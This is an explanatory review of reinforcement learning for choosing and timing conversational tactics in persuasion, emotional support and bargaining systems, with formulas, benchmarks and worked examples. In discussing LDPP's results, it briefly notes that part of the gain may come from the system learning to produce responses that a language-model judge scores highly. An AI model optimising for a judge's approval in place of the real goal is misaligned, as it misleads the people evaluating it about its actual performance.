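# Reinforcement learning for conversational strategy: does it teach when to change tactics, and how can one check?

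## How reinforcement learning is applied to conversational tactics

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat well-rewarded actions. Researchers have applied it to conversation since the late 1990s, first in telephone systems that looked up information and now in language models that bargain, comfort, tutor or raise money. In these newer uses, the other person may not share the system's aim or may need help to reach it, so an early message often has to prepare them for a later one. It is an open question whether such training teaches a system when to change its approach, or only which approaches earn the most reward on average. The terms used to discuss this question come from an older theory of sequential decisions.

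### One request over ten turns

A volunteer for a children's charity might have ten turns to persuade a stranger online to donate, where a turn is one message from the volunteer plus the stranger's reply. The volunteer asks whether the stranger has heard of the charity, describes its record, tells a story about a child in a war zone, answers a question about where the money goes, mentions having already donated, and near the end asks for a small sum. Each of these is a tactic, which many papers call a "strategy". A tactic is a labelled kind of conversational move, not its specific wording, so "Have you heard of us?" and "Do you know our work?" are the same tactic. At every turn, the volunteer either keeps the current tactic or switches to another.

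To make this a learning problem, a designer must first define the state, which is the information used to make the next choice. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011) say in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, first published in 2002, that the state should contain all or most of the information that matters for choosing the next action. A full transcript would work, as would a summary such as "turn six, the stranger has asked about the money, no request yet", provided that it leaves out nothing important. A policy is a rule that maps each state to a tactic, or to a probability for each tactic.

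The reward is a number that arrives after a turn, and the return is the total for one conversation:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ⁹r₁₀

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. Suppose the only reward is a 1 for a promise to donate, given when the conversation ends (a terminal reward). With γ = 1, a promise at turn ten is worth as much as a promise at turn five. With γ = 0.95, seen from the opening message, a promise at turn ten is worth about 0.63 and one at turn five about 0.81, so the volunteer does better by getting the promise sooner. Singh and colleagues found that reasonable choices of γ made no difference to their learned policy, and they used no discount. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also sets γ to 1. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng,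 Zhang and colleagues, 2024) favours short conversations in another way, by subtracting 0.1 for every turn that does not finish the job. Ignoring any discount, a success worth 1 then brings a total of 0.8 at turn three and 0.3 at turn eight.

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onward under the current policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the next tactic is a and the policy is followed after that. The advantage of a tactic, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it does than the policy's average in that state. Suppose the stranger has just asked where the money goes. From here, facts about the charity's record lead to a donation 55% of the time and an emotional story 30% of the time. The current policy picks the facts 40% of the time and the story otherwise. The value of the state is 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.40, so the facts have an advantage of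 +0.15 and the story has one of −0.10. Training should make the facts more likely in this state, but not necessarily at other points in the conversation.

One common way to make that adjustment, the policy gradient, changes the policy's parameters θ after each sampled conversation:

θ ← θ + α · ∇log π(a | s) · (G − b)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of the chosen tactic, α sets the step size and b is a baseline, such as the average return so far. The update raises the probability of the tactics used in a conversation if its return is above b and lowers it if the return is below b.

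Training can be offline or online. In offline training, the system learns from recorded conversations, such as past appeals by human volunteers. In online training, it holds new conversations under its own policy and learns from the results. Offline training is inexpensive and doesn't risk annoying people, but if no volunteer in the recordings answered a question about money with a story, the system can't learn from them what would have happened. Online training lets the system try such untested responses, but it requires a great many conversations, so most current work trains against simulated users, which are programs that play the other person.

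### What the volunteer cannot see

A problem is a Markov decision process if the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The donation case does not quite fit, because the volunteer sees only the stranger's replies. Much of what drives the next reply is hidden, such as whether the stranger trusts charities, is short of money this month, or was moved or irritated by the last story. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

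The textbook response is to keep a probability for each possible hidden state, called a belief, and to revise it after every reply. In the notation of Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, slightly simplified, the update is:

b′(s′) = η · P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each hidden state after action a, the first probability is how likely the observed reply o is in that state, and η rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the volunteer starts with a probability of 0.5 that the stranger is open to giving, and the stranger's attitude does not change during this exchange. The volunteer asks about past donations and hears "not really my thing". If open people answer like that 20% of the time and closed people 60% of the time, the probability of "open" falls from 0.5 to 0.25.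 A policy can then choose a tactic based on that probability instead of picking one state and treating it as certain.

Systems built on language models rarely do this calculation. They feed the whole conversation so far to the model, and Deng and colleagues treat that history as the state. This is legitimate because the history contains all the evidence the system has. But two users can have identical conversations for six turns and still need different responses on the seventh, and the value of a tactic at that point is an average over both users.

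The second difficulty is that the reward comes late. If the stranger agrees at turn ten, the return is 1, and the simplest training rule reinforces every tactic in the conversation equally, including the war story at turn four that nearly ended it. Averaging over many conversations should separate the tactics that helped from those that didn't, but ten tactics over ten turns allow ten billion different sequences. Ma and colleagues also point out that a single conversation mixes the effect of a tactic with the effect of its wording and with chance in what followed.

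Value functions were the classic remedy. Walker (2011), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, a paper originally from 2000, explains the principle: once the final state of a conversation has a utility, one can calculate the utilities of all the earlier states from it. The recursion is:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the expected immediate reward, and the maximum runs over the tactics a′ available in the next state. A tactic that tends to lead to promising states gets a high value even though its immediate reward is zero. However, the method can only use distinctions that the states record. If the summary lumps together a stranger who asked about the money out of interest and one who asked out of suspicion, the calculation cannot separate them.

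### From telephone menus to language models

Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert were the first to model conversation between a person and a machine as a Markov decision process, in the late 1990s. The best-documented early test with real callers is probably NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, which Singh and colleagues built at AT&T. The system chose only whether to open with "How may I help you?" or ask for one item at a time, and whether to confirm the caller's answers. With two options in each of 42 states, there were 2⁴² possible policies, or over four trillion. The researchers had the system choose at random in 311 conversations with 54 employees, used the results to estimate how often each action led from one state to another, and computed the best policy for the resulting model. The share of completed tasks rose from 52% under random choices to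 64% when 21 new callers used the learned policy. This fair-sized gain fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the callers' own ratings of the system did not improve.

Walker had already considered this gap between completion and satisfaction. She trained ELVIS, a system that read email over the phone, on 219 conversations. She argued that satisfaction, task completion, or saved effort would not be adequate as the only reward, so she estimated a combined performance measure from data.

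Jason Williams and Steve Young set out the partially observable version in 2007. They were concerned more with mishearing than with the user's mood. Speech recognisers of the period got 15% to 30% of words wrong in many real settings, so a system could not be sure what the user had just said. In *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, Williams (2010) recalls that the first systems of this kind were "toy" ones, but showed the benefit of the approach. Scaling up was difficult because, as Young and colleagues note, the states, actions and possible observations in a moderately sized system can each number more than ten billion. Designers therefore had to use approximations, such as tracking only the few most likely states.

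Neural networks replaced much of the hand-built machinery but introduced a new problem. When He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, applied reinforcement learning to a bargaining model that chose its own words, the model became repetitive. Under each of their three rewards, the three most common sentences made up between 82% and 100% of its output. They fixed this by using reinforcement learning only to choose a coarse move, such as "propose 150 dollars", and having a separate component write the sentence.

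Many current systems still use that division. Deng and colleagues paired a small trainable planner with a frozen large language model. The planner picks a tactic, a fixed table turns it into an instruction, and the large model writes the message. In emotional support conversations, the planner's success rate was 73% when it was trained only to imitate human examples and 85% when reinforcement learning was added. Language models played both the user and the judge in this test.

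Other researchers train the language model itself. ArCHer, a method from 2024, estimates the value of whole utterances and uses the estimates to adjust the model token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Ma and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their model first writes a tactic label and then a message that fits it, and training adjusts both. Successes on the donation task rose from 42 to 46 in 100 simulated conversations, a small difference for a test of that size.

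### The three standard tasks

Most of this research draws on the same three collections of conversations between people.

| Task | System's role | Typical tactic labels | Average human conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support (ESConv) | Supporter | Question; restatement or paraphrasing; reflection of feelings; self-disclosure; affirmation and reassurance; providing suggestions; information; others | 29.8 messages, of which the supporter writes 14.1 |
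| Donation persuasion (PersuasionForGood) | Persuader | Logical, emotional and credibility appeals; foot-in-the-door; self-modelling; personal story; donation information; questions about the charity, the task and the person | 10.43 turns, with both sides speaking in each |
| Price negotiation (CraigslistBargain) | Usually the buyer | Propose a price; inquire; inform; take a stance; social talk; other | 9.2 turns, counting each side's message |

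Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, built the ESConv dataset by training crowd workers to support other workers who had described a real problem. Supporters picked a tactic before writing each message, so the labels record what they intended rather than a later reader's guess. The tactics are grouped under three stages (exploration, comforting and action), which supporters could reorder as needed. The main measure of success is the intensity of the help-seeker's negative emotion, rated from 1 to 5. It fell from 4.04 to 2.14 on average, but the researchers mostly kept conversations in which it had dropped by at least a point, so the average doesn't show what a typical supporter achieves. ESConv had 330 citations by June 2025, according to *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of support systems.

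The volunteer's case comes from *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019). They paired 1,285 online workers in 1,017 conversations and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay to Save the Children. The label "foot-in-the-door" means starting with a small request and following it with a larger one, and "self-modelling" means announcing one's own donation as an example. The team labelled 300 of the conversations sentence by sentence, because half the turns contained more than two sentences with different purposes, so later systems that assume one tactic per turn simplify the data. Of the people being persuaded, 54% donated, entering the amount privately after the chat. Ma and colleagues instead score 1 if the simulated user makes a voluntary commitment that still stands when the conversation ends. It may well be easier to say yes to the person asking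 than to enter an amount afterwards.

For CraigslistBargain, He and colleagues collected 6,682 negotiations over items from real advertisements. Both sides see the listing price, and only the buyer sees the buyer's target. The usual score for a buyer is the sale-to-list ratio:

(deal price − seller's target) / (buyer's target − seller's target)

In one example, a television is listed at 275 dollars, the buyer hopes to pay 192, and they settle on 225. The buyer's score is (225 − 275) / (192 − 275), or about 0.60, where 1 means the buyer paid the target price and 0 means the buyer paid the listing price. In the newer papers, a failed negotiation also scores 0. It makes sense to read this score alongside the share of conversations that reach a deal, because reinforcement learning raised the score of Deng and colleagues' planner from 0.23 to 0.34 while deals fell from 66% to 61%.

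Tasks with the same name differ considerably between studies. Deng and colleagues use eleven tactics for bargaining, while Ma and colleagues use six. Ma and colleagues also expand the ten donation tactics to thirteen labels by adding moves such as praise and the request itself. For emotional support, one team reports how often a judge model rates the problem as solved within eight turns. The other averages two judged scores, one for emotional improvement and one for the feasibility of the plan the user leaves with. An 85% on the first measure therefore cannot be ranked against a 0.62 on the second.

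### How long "long-horizon" is

In this literature, a long horizon means roughly ten to thirty decisions within one conversation. Ma and colleagues allow up to thirty turns. Deng and colleagues stop every conversation after eight, fewer than the fourteen messages a human supporter in ESConv typically writes over 22.6 minutes.

Most systems learn from many users' conversations and then apply the same policy to each new person. *AURA* (Tang and Shang, 2025) describes a survey chatbot that also learns during the session. It starts with value estimates from 96 earlier conversations and revises them after each reply, over ten to fifteen exchanges, to suit the person answering. In both designs, the return counts only rewards from a single conversation. Cases such as a volunteer who writes again next month or a companion app that someone opens every evening would need a return that spans sessions,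 but none of the three standard tasks includes a second conversation.

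## Choosing a tactic and choosing when to change it

Choosing a tactic and choosing when to change it may not be separate skills. A policy assigns a tactic to every state. If it picks the best tactic in every state, it will switch from asking questions to making a request at exactly the turn where a request becomes the better choice. A system that knows the best tactic for each state would therefore have nothing left to learn about timing.

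Theory supports the objection. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) recall in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that, in a Markov decision process with discounted rewards and no time limit, one fixed rule from states to actions is optimal from every starting point. In each state, the rule takes the action with the highest expected total discounted reward. Courses of action that last several turns can't improve on it. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), who introduced the standard framework for such courses of action in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, concede that "one can ultimately do just as well with primitive actions", meaning single steps.

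A cap on the number of turns changes this only a little. The best action then also depends on how many turns are left, so the state has to include the turn number. A volunteer on the last of ten turns has no reason to ask another question, whatever the stranger has said, so it is sometimes correct to change tactics because of the turn number alone.

The argument holds only if the state contains everything relevant and the learner has tried everything. Sutton and colleagues prove that one of their learning methods reaches the optimal values if the learner takes every action in every state infinitely often, a condition no dialogue system comes close to meeting.

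Hidden facts about the user are not enough to defeat the objection, which still holds with beliefs in place of states. A belief is the set of probabilities for the possible hidden states. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that once an agent has correctly computed its belief, nothing else in its past would help it choose.

So the best possible policy has no separate timing component. The distinction between choosing a tactic and choosing when to change it matters for the policies people can train, which rely on incomplete states and limited data.

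### Where the two come apart

*DiPS*, a system by Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), chooses tactics using a state that omits information needed to decide when to change them. Its operator tries to persuade residents to leave their homes before a wildfire arrives. At each turn, a learned value function picks one of several operator personas, such as an empathetic or a directive one, and a language model writes the message in that style. The researchers treat the resident's beliefs, emotions and sense of risk as hidden, but the value function's state is only a numerical summary of the resident's recent utterances. It does not record which persona has been speaking or for how long. If a resident says much the same thing at turns two and nine, the system will tend to choose the same persona both times.

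Some tactics also need several turns to work. Suppose that three turns of listening make a request likely to succeed, and that an untrained policy picks among six tactics at random. The chance that it listens three times in a row, starting from any given turn, is 1 in 216. Even when it listens, the estimated value of listening depends on what the policy does next. If it usually follows a good question with a premature request, the question will look useless. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that learn at several time scales, counts this among the reasons for committing to a course of action, because the agent then explores coherent stretches of behaviour instead of isolated steps.

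Changing tactics can itself lower the chance of success. Suppose that, from this point in a conversation, presenting facts would lead to a donation 50% of the time and telling a story 53% of the time, but that switching abruptly to either one lowers its figure by 5 percentage points. A volunteer who is already telling a story should continue, and so should one who is presenting facts, because switching to a story would succeed only 48% of the time. The best tactic for the same stranger therefore depends on the one already in use, so a policy needs the current tactic in its state to choose correctly in both cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that switching personas in mid-conversation may make the operator incoherent. This is one possible reason they give for why their system succeeded in 17 of 27 conversations with simulated residents, while a plain language model succeeded in 22.

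Training data may contain no changes of tactic. In the *DiPS* data, each conversation keeps one persona throughout, so the data can show which persona suits which resident, but not how residents react to a change. The trained system does switch, because the learning method can join pieces of different conversations where the states look alike, but it has to extrapolate the value of a switch. With people playing the residents, the trained system won agreement in 44 of 54 conversations, compared with 42 for the plain language model. Even a larger advantage could have come entirely from matching personas to residents, with no skill in timing. The same ambiguity arises whenever a test reports only a success rate and the share of turns given to each tactic.

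### Tactics with a stopping rule

To discuss timing separately, one needs a way to describe a tactic that lasts. Sutton and colleagues call it an option and define it by three parts:

o = ⟨I, π, β⟩

I is the set of states in which the option can start, π is the rule for acting while it runs, and β(s) is the probability that it stops on reaching state s. In their example, an option for opening a door can start wherever a door is present, its policy covers reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and it stops when the door is open. The volunteer's "listen" option could start at any turn, produce questions and reflections while it runs, and stop when the stranger shows interest in helping. A one-turn tactic is an option with β = 1 in every state.

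The stopping rule may also depend on what has happened since the option began, including how many turns have passed. Sutton and colleagues allow this so that an option can time out. A fixed schedule is therefore a chain of options that stop by turn count alone. To choose when to change tactics, a policy needs at least one stopping rule that responds to the user.

In the simplest way of running options, known as call-and-return, the agent picks one, follows it until it stops and then picks again. The drawback is commitment. If the stranger interrupts a planned run of questions with "So how do I give?", the volunteer would have to finish the questions first. Sutton and colleagues' remedy is to compare two numbers at every step: Q(s, o), the value of continuing the current option, and V(s), the value of choosing again. The agent interrupts when

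Q(s, o) < V(s)

They prove that interrupting in this way never lowers the expected return, and raises it wherever an interruption could occur. In one example, an agent crosses a plane using controllers that each head for a landmark. It takes 600 steps if it must reach each landmark before turning to the next, and 474 if it may interrupt and cut the corners. The best route without landmarks takes 425. The proof assumes that the options are fixed and their values are correct. If the values are estimated from a few thousand simulated conversations, an interruption can easily be a mistake.

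Recent work on language-model agents builds the stopping decision into the model's output. In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a single model write three things at every turn: the word KEEP or SWITCH, the current subgoal, and an action. In the terms of a conversation, with hₜ for the history, oₜ for the tactic and uₜ for the utterance, the probability of a turn is:

π(qₜ, oₜ, uₜ | hₜ, oₜ₋₁) = π(qₜ | hₜ, oₜ₋₁) · π(oₜ | hₜ)^qₜ · π(uₜ | hₜ, oₜ)

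Here qₜ is 1 for a switch and 0 for a keep. On a keep turn the middle factor becomes 1, because the old tactic carries over. Suppose the volunteer is listening, the probability of switching is 0.2, and the probability of choosing a request after a switch is 0.5. The probability of moving to a request at this turn is then 0.10. The advantage of the factorisation is that "when" and "which" have separate probabilities, which a designer can inspect and, as Peng and colleagues do, train with separate credit. It makes no new behaviour possible, because a policy that picks a tactic afresh at every turn could also give the request a probability of 0.10.

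A model that explicitly decides when to switch can still decide badly. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) retrained *HiPER* with a smaller model on simulated household chores and online shopping. By the end of training, the agent was replacing a one-turn-old subgoal on 55% of turns in the household task and 60% in the shopping task. It also kept subgoals too long on 15% and 11% of turns. Because the researchers set the rough limits for "too short" and "too long" in advance, at two and eight turns, these figures show that the model changed subgoals very often, but not whether a particular change came at the right moment. Neither task involves persuading or helping a person.

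### Learning when to stop

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced option-critic, a method that learns stopping rules from the return. Training raises the probability of stopping in a state when the advantage of continuing, A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s), is negative, and lowers it when the advantage is positive. For example, if continuing to listen is worth 0.40 and choosing again is worth 0.46, the advantage is −0.06, so the listening option becomes more likely to end in that state. In a grid of four connected rooms, the learned options tended to end near the doorways, although nobody had specified that doorways mattered.

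Options learned in this way often shrink to a single step. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, explain why. If choosing again means taking the most valuable option available, continuing the current option can never be worth more, because the current option is one of the candidates. The advantage of continuing is then zero or negative everywhere, so training never lowers the probability of stopping. Liu and Jing prove that if the stopping test and the chooser use the same values, this training approaches a rule that ends the option at every step. As the opening objection held, the system then reconsiders its tactic every turn, as an ordinary policy does, though it may pick the same one again.

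Their experimental results are consistent with this. In one version of the four-room task, agents with a learned stopping rule needed an expected 962.5 steps to reach the goal with one option and 117.4 with eight. Agents forced to stop at every step needed 963.2 and 122.5, so the improvement from having more options did not come from learned stopping. The two rules can differ when the chooser sometimes explores and the stopping test does not, and in another version of the task learned stopping helped with two options and hurt with eight. A keep/switch output trained only on the return may therefore add nothing to a conversational policy that reconsiders its tactic every turn.

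*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) gives the decision some content by subtracting a deliberation cost η from the reward whenever an option ends. Training then uses A(s, o) + η instead of A(s, o), so η acts as a margin in favour of continuing. In the listening example, η = 0.05 gives −0.01, which still favours stopping, while η = 0.10 gives +0.04, which favours continuing. Ignoring any discount, the average penalty is η/3 per turn for an option that lasts three turns on average, and η per turn for one that ends every turn.

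Harb and colleagues meant the switching penalty to represent computing time, since choosing an option may require slow planning, while following one takes little computation. In conversation, the penalty could represent the confusion or irritation that a change of approach causes. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) note in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* that a penalty that is too low fails to prevent constant switching, and one that is too high stops the agent from adapting. They replace the fixed penalty with the value of the current option minus that of its best alternative, or zero if the difference is negative. If listening is worth 0.60 and the best alternative 0.46, the penalty for stopping is 0.14. If the value of listening falls to 0.40, the penalty is zero. In a simulated pinball game whose target moved partway through training, this agent succeeded in 52% of the first ten episodes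 after the move, compared with 18% for an agent with a fixed penalty. That is a large difference, but it may not carry over to conversation, because an agent can't observe a user's readiness as fully as it can a ball's position.

### A user who is ready only briefly

A small invented case shows how much timing can matter without leaving any trace in the usual statistics. There are two tactics, listening and making a request. The user becomes ready for a request after N listening turns, where N is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. On becoming ready, the user gives a signal, such as asking what would help, and then stays ready for one further listening turn. The system may make one request, which ends the conversation with a reward of 1 or 0. A request after s listening turns succeeds if

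N ≤ s ≤ N + 1

| User is ready after | Ask at the signal | Ask after 1 turn | Ask after 2 turns | Ask after 3 turns | Ask after 4 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 listening turn | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails | fails |
| 2 listening turns | succeeds | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| 3 listening turns | succeeds | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Success rate | 3/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

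A policy that waits for the signal always succeeds. The fixed schedule "listen twice, then ask" succeeds two times in three, and no other fixed schedule does better. Over three conversations, one with each kind of user, the waiting policy listens for one, two and three turns, while the fixed schedule listens for two turns each time. Both policies therefore use six listening turns and three requests. Over many conversations, they have the same tactic frequencies, with two thirds of turns spent listening and one third asking.

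In this case, the theory is right whether or not the state records the signal, but a learner can learn timing only if it does. The opening objection leaves this out. Suppose the state records only the number of listening turns so far. After two of them, a request succeeds with two users out of three, and another listening turn can't improve on that. A learner with unlimited data would correctly find the best tactic in every state and end up with a fixed schedule. If the state also records whether the signal has appeared, the same learner finds that after two listening turns without the signal, a request is worth 0, because the user must be the one who needs three, and waiting is worth 1.

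The benefit of adapting the timing is limited by how reliably the system notices the signal. Suppose it misses the signal with probability m, gets no second chance to notice it, and asks after three listening turns if it has noticed nothing. It then fails only with users who were ready after one turn and whose signal it missed, so its success rate is 1 − m/3. With m = 0.3 it succeeds 90% of the time. With m = 1 it always follows the schedule "listen three times, then ask" and succeeds two thirds of the time.

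### What counts as having learned timing

These results suggest a working definition: a policy has learned timing if its switches depend on the user's behaviour in a way that improves the return over the best fixed schedule. If J is the expected return over a given population of users, the improvement means

J(π) > max J(σ)

where σ ranges over the fixed schedules. Dependence on the user is not enough without the improvement. A policy that makes its request whenever the user mentions the weather does respond to the user, but nothing in the example suggests that it would gain by doing so.

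The trained system has to be compared with the best fixed schedule, because it can beat a weak one just by switching tactics at a better fixed turn. For example, a system that learns to listen for two turns before asking doubles the success rate of one that asks after a single turn, without using anything the user writes. The best schedule is easy to find with two tactics and one switch, but ten tactics and ten turns require a search, which should use the same users and reward as the training.

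With more than two tactics, the improvement might also come from choosing the right tactic for each user rather than the right moment to switch. For example, an operator who always switches at turn three, but to empathy with frightened residents and to facts with sceptical ones, could do better than any sequence written in advance. To isolate timing, the comparison schedule should fix only the turns at which switches happen and let the next tactic depend on what the user has said. Another check is to keep a policy's switches but shuffle their timing between conversations.

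The definition applies to a policy together with a population of users. If every user became ready after exactly two listening turns and stayed ready for one more, "listen twice, then ask" would always succeed, and no policy could show that it had learned timing.

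## Preparing the tactic labels, training conversations and simulated users

Before training, a designer has to decide what counts as a tactic, which conversations the system will learn from and what will simulate the user. A poor choice on any of these can make it impossible for the system to learn when to change tactics, however good the training method is.

### What counts as a tactic

A system switches tactics only when its label changes, so the set of labels determines which switches are possible. Suppose a volunteer describes a charity's accounts, cites a study of its results and then tells a story about a child. This counts as two switches if credibility, logical and emotional appeals have separate labels, but as none if they share one label. With a shared label, training cannot teach the planner when to move from figures to a story.

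Experts usually write the labels by hand. Besides their bargaining and support labels, Deng and colleagues use five for a tutoring task in which students translate sentences from English into Italian. Such labels are easy to read and count, but they hide the wording. Ma and colleagues express the loss as the variation in value between messages that share a label:

E[Var(Q(x, k, u) | x, k)]

Here x is the situation, k the label and u the message. Suppose a gentle request would lead to a donation 60% of the time and a blunt one 20%, and the system writes each half the time. The label "request" then has a value of 0.4, and the variance between the two wordings is 0.04. When a blunt request fails, a learner that records only labels will treat the failure as evidence that the request came too early, even if the wording was at fault.

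He, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues*, object that hand-made labels cost a lot of expert time and may leave out useful moves. Their system, LDPP, finds its own tactics in recorded conversations. An encoder reads one message from the supporter or persuader and spreads it over K learned vectors, so that a message might be 70% vector 3 and 30% vector 8. The weighted sum of the vectors is the message's tactic:

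z = Σ pₖ(u) · Zₖ

A small adapter then turns z into input for a frozen language model, which tries to rebuild the original message from z and the conversation so far. Training adjusts the encoder and the vectors until the model can do this.

These latent tactics can be finer-grained than any expert's list, but they have no names or clear boundaries. Nearly every message gets a slightly different mixture, so the system changes tactic a little at every turn, and anyone studying its timing has to decide how large a change counts as a switch. The vectors could also record topic or tone instead of tactics, if that helps to rebuild the message.

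Whole personas, such as those in the wildfire system *DiPS*, also obscure switches between tactics. Within one persona, a language model chooses when to ask, reassure or urge, and no label records the choice. The tactics can change five times in ten turns while the persona stays the same. For studying timing, the most useful labels are probably those that mark changes a user would notice.

### The standard planner, step by step

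Deng and colleagues' planner, PPDPP, is a common starting point for work with hand-made labels, and both the LDPP paper and Ma and colleagues compare their systems with it. PPDPP is a fairly small language model, RoBERTa-large, that outputs only a tactic label.

Training starts with recorded human conversations, including 1,040 for emotional support. At each turn, the planner receives the messages so far and predicts the tactic label of the next human message. Training then makes the correct label more probable. This supervised stage teaches the planner to imitate average human timing, whether or not that timing is good.

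The planner is then trained in conversations with simulated users. One language model plays a patient, based on a description of the patient's problem, and another plays the therapist. At each turn, the planner picks a label, the therapist model writes a message to match, and the patient model replies. A third model answers a multiple-choice question about how close the conversation is to its goal. Because its answers vary, the researchers sample several and average the scores. If the average reaches a threshold, the conversation ends as a success. Otherwise, the planner receives a penalty of 0.1 and the conversation continues, up to turn eight.

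After each conversation, a policy-gradient update adjusts the planner, weighting each tactic by the total reward from its turn onward. If a conversation succeeds at turn five with a reward of 1, the first tactic gets a weight of 0.6 and the last gets a weight of 1, ignoring any discount. The update therefore reinforces the last tactic more strongly than the ones that prepared for it.

The researchers do not use the human conversations after the initial supervised training. They base the practice conversations only on the case descriptions, so whatever the planner learns about switching beyond imitation comes from how one language model reacts to another. The planner's input contains only the messages, not the labels it chose earlier, so it has to infer from the text which tactic it has been using and for how long.

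### Which recordings can teach timing

Recorded conversations can teach timing only if they contain switches at varied moments from comparable states. In every situation where the trained system may face the decision, the people in the recordings must sometimes have kept the current tactic and sometimes replaced it:

0 < μ(switch | s) < 1

Here μ is the rule the recorded speakers followed, and the state s includes the current tactic. If every volunteer asks for money at turn six, the recordings contain no evidence about asking at turn three. Even if every volunteer times the request perfectly, asking exactly when the stranger shows interest, a system can copy the habit but can't learn from the outcomes whether waiting one more turn would have worked better.

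Recordings with varied timing are still misleading if states that look the same differ in ways that affect success. Suppose they cover 100 warm strangers and 100 cool ones. Asking at turn six instead of turn three raises success from 80% to 90% with warm strangers and from 10% to 40% with cool ones. The volunteers sense who is warm, so at turn three they ask 80 of the warm strangers and only 20 of the cool ones, and they ask the rest at turn six. Early requests then succeed 66 times in 100, and late requests 50 times in 100. A learner whose state leaves out the stranger's warmth will come to favor asking early, even though asking late works better with both groups.

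The number of cases to cover also grows quickly. Eight tactics that have each run for one to four turns, three kinds of user reaction and eight possible next tactics make 768 combinations. The 1,040 support conversations in PPDPP's training set contain roughly 14,700 supporter messages, or about 19 per combination. Supporters tend to repeat the same patterns, so many combinations will have no messages. A designer who can collect new conversations can fill some gaps by making the system switch tactics at random on a small share of turns, much as NJFun's builders had it choose its actions at random.

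Offline value learning learns more from the same recordings because it can join parts of different conversations. LDPP uses implicit Q-learning, which fits two estimates together. Q(h, z), the value of tactic z after history h, moves towards r + γV(h′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next history. V(h) moves towards a high average of Q over the tactics that people used in the recordings. This average is an expectile, which weights the squared errors of values above it by τ and those below it by 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 it is the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the highest value in the data.

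A learner can in effect discover "listen, then make a request" from two recordings that contain no example of it. In one, the volunteer listens, the stranger asks what would help, and the volunteer goes on listening and gets nothing. In the other, the volunteer tells a story, the stranger asks what would help, the volunteer makes a request and the stranger donates. If the learner treats the two moments when the stranger asks as the same state, then making a request in that state is worth 1 and listening is worth 0. With τ = 0.9, the value of the state is 0.9. Listening at the start also gets a value of 0.9 because it led to that state, even though the only conversation that began with listening failed.

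LDPP's planner then imitates the recorded tactics, weighting each one by exp(βA), where A is its advantage. With β = 1, an advantage of 0.5 gives a weight of 1.65 and an advantage of −0.5 gives 0.61. In an earlier phase, the planner imitates only turns whose reward exceeds a threshold. The value estimates still use the rejected turns, which makes sense because a failed switch is also evidence about when to switch.

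On a large collection of emotional support conversations, He and colleagues report a success rate of 90% for LDPP and 56% for PPDPP. On the donation task, the rates are 80% and 75%. Without the final stage of reinforcement learning, LDPP's rate drops to 62% on emotional support and 57% on donation, so that stage accounts for much of the result. ChatGPT scored the turns used in training, and a ChatGPT model also judged the test conversations, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce responses that such a judge scores highly. These success rates don't measure whether LDPP learned when to switch tactics.

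Joining parts of different conversations goes wrong when the parts don't fit together. A stranger who asks what would help after hearing a moving story may be readier to give than one who asks after some polite questions. No two full histories are identical, so the network has to match them by similarity, and it may treat these two as equivalent. Also, if a history occurs only once in the data, the data can't show whether the tactic was good or the outcome was lucky, and choosing tactics by their average outcome favours the lucky ones.

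Stitching also cannot provide examples of a switch that never occurs in the recorded conversations. Each recorded conversation in *DiPS* has only one persona, so any prediction of how a resident would react to a change is a guess.

### What the policy needs as input

A policy can decide when to change tactics only if its input includes the current tactic, how long that tactic has run, how the user has reacted since it began and, where turns are limited, the turn number. For example, the input might be "turn 6, storytelling for 3 turns, replies down from 25 words to 6". It has to compare the user's replies with their earlier ones, because six-word replies don't indicate boredom in someone who always writes that briefly.

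A full transcript already contains most of this, but the model has to infer the tactic from the wording. Adding the earlier labels takes almost no extra work and makes that inference unnecessary.

The policy's input should leave out the simulated user's hidden state. A simulator can supply an exact number for a user's willingness to donate, but a policy trained on that number would lack information it relies on when talking with a real person. Ma and colleagues give their policy only the conversation and the facts that someone in its role would know. They give the hidden state to a separate value estimator that is used only during training.

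### A simulated user with beliefs and intentions

The simplest simulated user is a language model with a prompt that describes a person. The model's general habits determine how that person's mind changes. Ma and colleagues built Cog-Sim to make these changes explicit. Each user has up to four beliefs, three desires and three intentions, each with a strength between 0 and 4. Each user also has an emotional state and a fixed set of personal parameters that describe how they handle arguments.

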